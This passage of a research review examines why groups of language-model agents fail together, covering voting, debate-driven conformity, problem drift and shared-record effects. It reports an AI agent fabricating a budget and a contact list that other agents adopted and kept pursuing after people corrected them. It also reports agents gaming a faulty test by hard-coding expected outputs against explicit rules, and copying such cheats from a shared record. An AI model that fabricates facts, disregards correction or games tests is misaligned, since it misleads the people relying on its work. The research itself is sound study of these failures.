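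Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found a clearer drop in correlation when the models came from different families. They used probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between models can easily outweigh a reduction of this size.

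Differences in accuracy matter for voting too. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from fifteen models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 2 percentage points worse on the easier tests and 10 points worse on the harder one, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were about equally good, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. On a set of mathematics problems where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

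Choosing models by how they behave may work better than choosing by developer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well each pair's responses compressed together, because texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed jointly. After adjusting for length and for which characters the texts contained, they used this measure to pick the most varied groups of five models. On ten other tests, these groups gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Correct majority answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4, and the remaining questions had no majority answer. This is a real improvement, but about nine in ten of the wrong majorities remained.

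Another option is to give each family of similar models a single vote, as *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes, so that a large family can't dominate. By its analysis, this helps when families differ in size and each is right more often than not, but not when they are all the same size. Giving similar agents less weight also hurts when they are right. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026), it helped when the largest group of similar agents was weaker than the others and hurt when that group was the strongest.

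In these studies a single good model often matched or beat the vote, but identifying that model requires questions with known answers. Such questions can also show how much room there is for improvement. Chen recommends counting how often every model in the group is wrong at once, because no vote can select a right answer that none of them gave. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the questions, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. The estimate is based on only 17 questions, and errors in automatic grading could account for some of them.

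## How discussion turns disagreement into a shared wrong answer

Unlike the agents in the previous section, agents in multi-agent debate read each other's answers. The idea is that an agent that has made a mistake will find it when it sees a better answer. Several recent studies have compared debate with having agents reconsider alone. Debate usually made agents agree more often, but it made the group's answer only slightly more accurate, if at all.

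### The original hope

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), three copies of ChatGPT debated each question by exchanging their reasoning as well as their answers.

In one example, agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly answered 595 and another answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent fixed the number of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds, and got 560. A round later, it wrote that it agreed with the other agent and answered 595.

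In the middle round, the agent found part of its own mistake. In the last round, it adopted the other agent's total without showing any calculation, and it could have written the same message if that total had been wrong.

Early results for debate were encouraging. On arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a vote of three agents 69.0%, and debate 81.8%. On school mathematics, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, though the difference between voting and debate is small enough to be due to chance. Sometimes every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which can't happen with a vote.

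The groups almost always converged on one answer. Du and colleagues described the agents as relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. Prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

### Why an exchange of answers may add nothing

A debate combines two things that could each improve accuracy, since the agents both discuss the question and vote on it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated them by also counting the votes before any discussion. These are the averages over seven tests for groups of five agents in a mesh:

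| Model | One agent | Vote without discussion | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Qwen's result depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where voting gave the right answer 99% of the time and five rounds of debate lowered this to 67%. Without that test, Qwen scored about the same with voting (73.2%) as with two rounds of debate (73.4%). The larger Qwen2.5-32B also scored about the same with both methods on the two tests it was given.

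Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of a debate. An agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Let p be the right answer's share of an agent's weights, S the total weight, and n the number of answers the agent reads. If the agents it reads hold the same belief on average, np of those answers will be right on average. The agent's expected new belief is then:

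(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

On average, a round of discussion doesn't change an agent's belief in the right answer, a property mathematicians call being a martingale. Suppose five agents choose between two answers, and each starts with a weight of 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one, which gives it a 60% chance of choosing the right one. On average, three of the five answers are right and two are wrong. Each agent adds these counts to its weights, which become 6 and 4, so the chance is still 60%.

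A single debate seldom follows the average. If all five agents happen to answer correctly, their belief in the right answer rises to 80%. If only one does, it falls to 40%, and they base their next answers on that lower belief. Some groups drift towards the right answer and others towards the wrong one, and the gains and losses cancel out.

Discussion can even make the group's vote slightly less accurate. By the same formulas, the majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before discussion and 66.7% of the time after one round. Each agent's second answer depends on the same five first answers, so if too many of those happen to be wrong, every agent is affected.

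The result depends on an agent's peers holding the same belief as the agent on average, which is true of identical agents in a mesh. In an extension to mixed groups, a group-wide measure of belief stays constant instead. The result also depends on every answer counting equally, whatever reasons come with it, so the model doesn't cover an agent that checks a peer's calculation and rejects it.

The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. But it would also stay flat if agents judged arguments and were misled about as often as they were corrected.

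Discussion can help if something favours right answers over wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues prevented agents from changing an answer once it was right, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%. Doing this requires knowing the right answer, so the result only shows how much accuracy could improve.

Other researchers have looked for practical substitutes. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs drift towards the truth if agents consider each other's confidence and more confident agents are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents trained to criticise what they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion beats voting under certain conditions.

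Some models meet these conditions better than others. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gained little from discussion, while Qwen3-4B kept improving on the vote. Agents' stated confidence may not be a good enough guide to whether they are right, though. In debates studied by Pitre and colleagues, confidence rose by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale when the group ended up wrong, but by only 5.5 when it ended up right. Final confidence averaged 89 in the wrong groups and 93 in the right ones.

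### The first exchange

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent first reads its peers' answers. Three copies of a model answered 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. In the debate condition, each agent then read its own previous answer and those of the others. In the control condition, called reflection, each agent reconsidered only its own answer for the same number of rounds.

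To find out when an agent settles on a new answer, Batra and colleagues took the cases in which it had changed its answer. They went back to the point where the agent had read the messages but not yet written any reasoning, and made it choose an answer immediately. They then checked how often this choice matched the answer it had eventually given:

| Model | After reading peers | Reconsidering alone |
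|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

For Qwen, about two thirds of the changed answers in a debate were therefore determined before the agent wrote the reasoning that appears to lead to them. A transcript in which an agent weighs the arguments and then changes its answer is weak evidence that the weighing caused the change.

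Part of the difference is to be expected, because an agent in a debate has usually just read the answer it will switch to, while an agent on its own has to work out a new one. A quick decision can also be a good one if the agent recognises a correct solution.

One of the controls is also hard to interpret. The gap between debate and reflection remained when Batra and colleagues inserted neutral filler text before the forced choice. When they inserted reasoning about an unrelated question, the gap shrank from 43 percentage points to 4.6, but mainly because the rate for agents on their own rose to 48%.

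Despite the early decisions, agents do respond to their peers' arguments. In a separate test on Qwen, reading a peer's reasoning without its final answer raised the probability of the peer's answer, relative to the agent's own earlier answer, by a factor of 3.7, compared with 1.8 for reading only the final answer. A note about the peer's past reliability had more influence than a note about its status, and a peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than one with no description.

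Agents also gave extra weight to text labelled as their own. Relabelling a peer's message as the agent's own earlier answer, with its wording unchanged, made the answer it contained 2.1 times as probable on Qwen and 3.7 times as probable on Gemma.

This preference can protect an agent against pressure. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B with scripted peers that all gave the same wrong answer, as in the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments with people. The model gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when it could not.

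Ni also examined the internal activity of agents that had switched to the majority's answer. In all four small models, this activity still contained the intermediate fact that had led to the original answer. Strengthening the internal representation of that fact restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in the other two. So a model can retain a fact without using it, and a group may agree less than its unanimous answers suggest.

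The first exchange is also where many debates go wrong. Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine, ethics and programming, mostly with three to seven agents and up to five rounds. They analysed the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Errors peaked in round two, when agents first saw each other's answers. Reasoning mistakes were less common than in round one, but agents more often agreed without proper checking. In later rounds, a growing share of the errors were failures to correct earlier ones.

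### Yielding, persuasion and second thoughts

An agent may change its answer because its peers disagree, because they gave a good reason, or simply because someone asked it to think again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes. They gave 4,900 difficult exam questions to five GPT-4o agents and selected the 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. Starting each time from the same first answer, each agent then answered again under three conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing its peers' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

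Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Most of the changes in a debate might therefore have happened without the debate. The wording of the request also made a difference on a set of science questions, where agents changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

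The next table sorts the changes by the least that it took to produce them. Each row after the first includes only agents that had kept their answer under the milder conditions and then switched to a peer's answer:

| What made the agent change | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.8% | 23.5% | 38.7% |
| Peers' answers without reasons | 960 | 36.4% | 30.7% | 32.9% |
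| Peers' answers with reasons | 487 | 30.0% | 34.1% | 35.9% |

The middle row is the clearest case of conformity because the agents had no new argument to consider, but they still corrected themselves slightly more often than they introduced an error. Agreement among several peers is some evidence for an answer, so following them isn't always a mistake.

The changes in the last row come closest to persuasion, and they did slightly more harm than good. These agents aren't typical, because they had already kept their answers twice, but the result shows that the reasons that persuade an agent aren't necessarily good.

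A fairer comparison accounts for how many peers support each answer and whether any agent has the right one. In that comparison, agents that saw only their peers' answers switched from wrong to right in 33.1% of the cases where they could, and from right to wrong in 24.4%. When they also saw the reasoning, both rates rose by a similar amount, to 40.4% and 32.1%. GPT-4o was somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the neutral model predicts, but reading its peers' reasoning mainly made it more likely to change its answer and hardly improved its ability to choose the right one.

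Of the agents that were wrong and stayed wrong on their own, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues also varied how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer, and a single right peer had limited influence against three wrong ones. The agent ended with the right answer 5.6% of the time if no peer had it, 14.0% if one did, 61.2% if two did and 89.2% if three did.

Reading each other's reasoning made the agents' majority vote no more accurate overall than reconsidering alone. The vote was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions before any revision, and on 77.35% after either kind of revision. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 group answers but turned another 107 from right to wrong. It also used 57% more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

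Discouraging conformity didn't help either. Hao and colleagues could predict fairly well which agents would switch to a peer's answer, but not whether switching would improve the answer. When they urged the fifth of agents most likely to switch to judge independently, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy didn't detectably change.

### The later rounds

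After three rounds, the groups in Batra and colleagues' experiment had gained little accuracy but agreed on more wrong answers:

| Model | Accuracy compared with a vote on the first answers | Unanimous wrong answers compared with reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (possibly chance) | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

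For Llama, unanimous wrong answers rose from 11.8% to 19.2% of questions. The accuracy gains from debate are even less impressive when compared with the results of agents that reconsidered alone. Only Llama did clearly better with debate, and that was because its accuracy fell when it reconsidered alone.

These figures exclude questions on which the software couldn't read one of the answers. Unreadable answers were most common before the discussion started. If Batra and colleagues had counted them as wrong, debate would have appeared to gain about three points over the vote, partly because it gave agents another chance to write their answer in the right format.

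Most of the new agreement came from two agents winning over the third. Groups that started with a two-to-one split became unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often when they debated as when they reconsidered alone. In 73% to 83% of these cases, depending on the model, they settled on the majority's original answer. When the original majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups unanimously adopted its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, without discussion.

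Batra and colleagues let some groups continue their discussion for twelve rounds. Of the groups that had disagreed at the start, 94% to 99% were unanimous at the end, compared with about 36% without discussion. By the effective-votes formula, three debating agents were then equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents that had reconsidered alone. Agreement among the debating agents was therefore hardly better evidence than one agent's answer.

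Depending on the model, 70% to 90% of groups made no further change after the first turn of debate. Between turns 6 and 11, the debating groups wrote about eight million tokens, and their results changed by half a percentage point.

Agreement is a better sign of a correct answer when it exists before any discussion. In Pitre and colleagues' experiments, debates that ended after a single round, before any agent had read another's answer, were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer debates. The longer debates were probably about harder questions, so the gap doesn't show that discussion made the answers worse. It is still a good reason to include the agents' initial answers in any record of a group's decision.

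### Right answers that groups had and lost

A group can end up wrong even if one of its members had the right answer. In 13.5% of all the debates in Pitre and colleagues' data, a minority started with the right answer and the group still ended up wrong. In 5.8%, the minority's answer prevailed. The imbalance was greater in larger groups:

| Agents | Correct minority overruled | Correct minority prevailed |
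|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.4% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 4.1% |
| 7 | 17.7% | 2.5% |

It was greatest on ethical questions, with 28.8% overruled and 1.9% prevailing. A majority vote on the first answers would have overruled all of these minorities, so these numbers don't show that debate is worse than voting.

Some of the same data seem to favour debate. In 20.7% of debates, the initial majority was wrong and the final answer was right, while the reverse happened in only 3.6%. This appears to contradict the studies in which discussion added little, but some of the initial majorities may have been wrong only because answers were missing, since at least one agent gave no definite answer at some point in 46.3% of debates. The experiment also had no agents that reconsidered alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reading what other agents wrote and how much from a second attempt.

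Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, included that comparison. They set up groups of ten identical agents and gave them three rounds to solve mathematics problems with unusually large numbers:

| Model | Agreement alone | Agreement in debate | Group right, alone | Group right, debate | Some agent right in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 64.5% |
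| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5% | 67.6% | 41.0% | 39.3% | 48.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 55.2% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 20.7% | 53.0% |

Ministral did worst by far. At least one agent had the right answer in 53.0% of cases, but the group chose it in only 20.7%. That was less than half the accuracy of groups whose members worked alone, and below the 24.7% a single agent scored in one attempt.

Ministral's agents agreed less often after debating, so conformity can't explain this collapse. Agents that had the right answer dropped it 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' solutions. Reading nine other solutions seems to have confused them. The length limits may have contributed, since each agent saw at most 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning and could write at most 350 of its own. On exam questions, where agents could write up to 1,024 tokens, Ministral's accuracy was only 3.3 points lower with debate than without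 it.

Qwen and Llama are better examples of conformity. Their agents agreed much more often after debating, but the groups were no more accurate. Llama's accuracy fell slightly, which could be due to chance. Qwen scored higher when given reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%) than when given its peers' reasoning about the problem at hand (58.8%), so relevant arguments had no measurable advantage. Across all models and tests, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as reconsidering alone.

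The difference between the last two columns is what a perfect judge could have gained by choosing among the ten answers, which no vote can do reliably. Lucky guesses can add to this difference, but they are much less likely for a calculation with large numbers than on a multiple-choice test, so the Ministral result probably reflects correct work that the group lost.

### What failed debates lacked

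In Pitre and colleagues' study, failed debates differed from successful ones more in agents' failures to recover from errors than in faulty reasoning. One such failure was sticking to a mistaken reading of the question after someone had offered a better one, which happened in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Another was agreeing too early, without checking, which happened in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones.

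The method exaggerates these differences. The labelling model was told which debates had failed and looked for explanations, but it labelled the successful ones without being told the outcome. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only large gaps. A rise from 8% to 60% is unlikely to come from the labelling alone.

Early agreement also seems to make agents less receptive to new evidence. Agents that had agreed too early were later 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result, and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction, as agents at the same stage of debates without early agreement. But agreeing too early was also more common after agents had ignored a correction, so these figures don't establish which caused which.

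Evidence from outside the discussion made the largest difference. Pitre and colleagues had groups answer the same questions with and without access to documents. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, access to documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Neither increasing the group from three agents to seven nor giving agents specialised roles had a significant effect on failures. Adding a supervisor made groups switch back and forth between answers less often but did not reduce their failure rate.

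This fits the neutral model of debate, in which exchanging answers alone does not tend to move agents towards the truth. A document can do so if it contains a fact that they lack. The two sets of questions were well suited to using documents, because they ask about specific facts that a model may lack. On medical exam questions, however, groups with textbooks and specialised roles were right about 64% of the time, no better than groups that saw only the question.

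### How far this applies to stronger models

Most of these experiments used small open-weight models. Batra and colleagues tested models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, and Bertalanič and Fortuna tested models with 7 to 8 billion. Choi and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion, and Pitre and colleagues tested models with up to 120 billion. Hao and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

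There is much less evidence on stronger models. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) examines whether agents' positions change in debates among three GPT-5.6 models and in a mixed group. Its review of earlier studies found that debate did not consistently outperform a single well-prompted model or a vote among a comparable number of answers.

Hao and colleagues did repeat some of their tests on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. In one, a single peer gave a wrong answer, either on its own or with a plausible but false argument. These are the shares of cases in which the agent adopted it:

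| Model | Wrong answer alone | Wrong answer with a plausible argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 23.4% | 54.4% |

The newer models look much harder to mislead partly because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to sway, which made its rates unusually high. In a broader test of about 14,000 cases where three out of four peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen3-Plus was only 2.1 percentage points less likely than GPT-4o to abandon a right answer. The false argument misled all three models more often than the wrong answer alone, so a model that resists simple peer pressure may still accept a convincing mistake.

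## How shared records, goals and habits drift away from the task

A wrong answer in a debate usually affects one question, but it does more damage if an agent saves it in a file or memory that other agents use. Agents can also share a working definition of a term, an interpretation of the task's requirements, or a habit such as passing tests by any available means, and all of these can drift away from the task.

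Reid and colleagues describe two ways this drift happens. In the first, one agent's fabrication enters the shared files, another agent treats it as real, and others adapt to that. In the second, agents adapt to each other's reading of the task until their reading no longer matches what people meant. They also point out that tests of conformity measure how easily an agent switches to a wrong answer, but not how firmly it then resists correction.

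### A contact list that never existed

The AI Village is a public experiment, run by AI Digest, in which models from several companies pursue a common goal. Each agent has its own computer, memory and internet access, and all of them share a group chat. In *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, on the AI Village blog, AI Digest describes the agents' attempt in May and June 2025 to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

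Early on, o3 invented a budget for the event. Later it invented a mailing list of 93 people, which became more firmly established at each step:

1. **A request.** o3 told Sonnet to look up the list. This gave Sonnet something to find, when what it needed was a claim to check.
2. **A file.** Sonnet took the request as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The name suggested that someone had exported 93 contacts from somewhere, so the empty file looked like a damaged copy of a real list.
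3. **A search.** All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts. According to Reid and colleagues, every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real.
4. **Failed corrections.** Several people told the agents repeatedly that the file did not exist and never had. The agents kept searching.
5. **A replacement.** Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, which produced the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. Sonnet made a similar list that included three venues, and o3 eventually added some media outlets.

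Accounts differ on how the search ended. The AI Village blog reports that the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed. Reid and colleagues write that a person stepped in after each agent had spent more than eight hours searching.

The corrections probably failed for several reasons. AI Digest observed that the other agents tended to take o3's inventions at face value and write them into their memories, where they would outlast a chat message. The agents also had some reason to trust a file over strangers in the chat, since any viewer could post there until August 2025, and AI Village notes that some of them trolled the agents. An unsuccessful search also doesn't prove that something is missing, because it could be in another folder.

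The agents' readiness to accept requests may also have contributed. AI Digest's profile page *o3* counts 192 requests that o3 made to other agents during its months in the Village. The other agents agreed to 96% of these requests and carried out 71%. o3 itself agreed to all 51 requests it received, so the others were not showing it special deference.

Using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading. A provenance tag showing that Sonnet had created the file without any source might have helped.

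Real information sometimes failed to spread. Gemini emailed the other agents a picture for the story, and they ignored it. AI Digest doesn't know why only some information enters the agents' common memory. One possible reason is that the list came with a task, while the picture required no action. This is a single case with models from 2025, so it shows how agents can come to treat a fabrication as fact but not how often that happens.

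### Debates that get worse as they continue

Agents can also lose track of a task within one conversation. *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "problem drift" and defines it as a systematic decline in performance as agents gradually diverge from the original task.

They measured it by having the agents give an answer after every round and scoring each answer from 0 to 1. If M(r) is the score in round r, the change in that round is:

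FOCUS(r) = M(r) − M(r−1)

FOCUS is the change in a group's score from one round to the next. A group of agents that has the right option in round 2 and a wrong one in round 3 gets a FOCUS of −1 for round 3. The sum of FOCUS over several rounds equals the last score minus the first. A debate has problem drift if that sum is negative, and it recovers if the score later returns to its earlier level.

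The measure is simple, but it doesn't record what the agents talked about. If the agents leave the subject without changing their answer, that doesn't count as drift, but an arithmetic mistake that makes the answer wrong does.

Becker and colleagues gave three agents different expert roles and had them discuss each problem for seven rounds, mainly using Llama-3.1-70B with a vote after each round. These are the results for seven of their ten tasks:

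| Task | Worse at some point | Worse at the end than at the start | Better at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 88.6% | 69.5% | 26.5% |
| Translation | 76.3% | 69.9% | 13.2% |
| Summarising news | 74.6% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| Following precise instructions | 20.8% | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| Common-sense puzzles | 14.9% | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Mathematical word problems | 8.4% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Questions that need several steps | 6.6% | 5.8% | 3.7% |

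In all ten tasks, more debates got worse than got better. The high rates for writing tasks are less alarming than they look, because the scores measure similarity to a reference text and slight rewording can lower them. Drift is rarer on multiple-choice questions but more serious, because the group has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The share of drifting debates that recovered ranged from 8.5% in translation to 45.4% on ethical questions.

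In 99% of debates, the agents first agreed within two rounds, but the experiment made them continue for seven. The results therefore mostly show what happens when agents have to keep talking after they have agreed.

The causes fit this interpretation. Eight people read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and labeled what had gone wrong, using more than one label where needed. The most common problem was a lack of progress, such as repetition, in 60 excerpts. Poor feedback appeared in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43. Repetition alone can't lower a score, but agents with nothing left to settle tended to propose small, unnecessary changes that lowered it. Only 35 involved going off topic or disregarding the instructions, which is closer to what "drift" normally means. In another 29, the readers found none of the listed problems.

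### What a drift detector can recover

Becker and colleagues built a detector that compares the answers from two consecutive rounds of debate and judges whether the second is worse. The detector uses the same model as the debating agents. On a set of exam questions, it caught 57% of the cases where the answer got worse, but only 15% of its alarms were correct.

Most alarms were false because the answer rarely got worse. The published figures imply that it got worse in about 24 of every 1,000 rounds. The detector would catch 14 of these and raise 78 false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 91%, whereas a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right almost 98% of the time.

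Becker and colleagues also tested two repairs, one in which a fourth agent gives the others feedback on their discussion and one in which the software discards the round and runs it again. To test the repairs separately from the detector, they triggered them using the known right answers. Without a repair, an average of 49 out of 373 debates drifted. Feedback reduced this to 39.7 and rerunning the round to 35.7. The paper's headline figure, that feedback removes 31% of drift, applies to weaker agents.

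In normal use, the detector has to trigger the repair. With Qwen2-7B, seven rounds of debate lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points compared with the first round, and feedback triggered by the detector reduced that loss to 0.08 points. With Llama, rerunning the round worked better than feedback, cutting the loss from 4.65 points to 2.59. Detection and feedback increased computation by 8.5%.

Even with repairs, neither model gained from the extra rounds on average. Stopping after the first round would have used less computation and given slightly more accurate answers. Becker and colleagues object that stopping early would lose the improvement in 4% to 38% of debates, depending on the task, and that some long-running systems can't stop. But to keep those improvements and avoid the more frequent declines, a system has to tell them apart, and the detector does this poorly.

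### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

A group's habits can also drift, even when every agent has the rule in its instructions. Vaid studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the expected wrong value for that one input.

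Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated.

One sentence in the team instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, explained the difference. In a follow-up, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out. Both groups had the same rule against cheating. The sentence apparently led agents to treat the task as passing the tests rather than writing correct code.

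In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap could reflect the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates too. Vaid ruled this out as the full explanation by planting cheats in the record and varying their number:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
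|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat produced most of the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the six commercial models, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

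### Why rejecting a cheat did not stop it

An accepted cheat could influence an agent through its label, which suggests that the system permits cheating, and through its code, which shows how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both.

The effect of the label supports the first explanation. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record contained the same cheat but added that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalised the agent. Some agents also said they copied the cheat because it had been accepted. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Agents' written reasons can be misleading, so the experiments that changed only the label are stronger evidence.

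But 68% is still very high for a cheat that has earned a penalty. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 out of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat gave agents passing code that they could not have written honestly. Rejecting bad work may therefore not stop the method from spreading if other agents can still read it. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would help.

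Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted in the team chat about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. In a separate experiment with unlabelled code, one cheater led 61 out of 80 agents to cheat when nobody posted a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note placed in the record above an honest agent's code, rather than in the team chat, had almost no effect. With the note, 78 out of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without it.

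The habit carried over to new work, but mainly within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, even though the record for that second problem was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. The contact list persisted because agents stored it, but these notes apparently left out most of what had made cheating seem acceptable.

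### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid also tested whether cheating spreads when agents see only part of a large group. Each of 12 networks had 256 agents, and each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code.

On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the rate was 12% after three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the others. Some of the cheating may have had another cause, because seeing honest neighbours fail the test raised the rate from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends on the task.

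The reported total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, and almost half comes from these networks. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. None of the tasks could be completed honestly, so cheating was probably more likely than in ordinary work. The results are strong evidence that a shared record can spread a violation, but they don't show how often this happens in deployed systems.

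### How a group gets stuck

Agents can also settle on a position that most of them would not have chosen from an even start. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from punitive versus rehabilitative justice to cats versus dogs.

In a typical group of 50 agents, the software picked one agent at a time, showed it the opinions of all the others, and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory and couldn't see their own previous choice.

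De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of the group by m, the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is +1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. The chance that an agent chooses A is then:

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. The parameter β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference, with a positive h favouring A. The formula fitted well for almost every combination of model and opinion pair. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, where each atom tends to align with its neighbours and with an outside field.

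Take invented values of β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A with a probability of 69%. If 90% of the group supports B, m is −0.8 and the probability falls to 8%. The group settles where the agents' choices reproduce the existing split, which means:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

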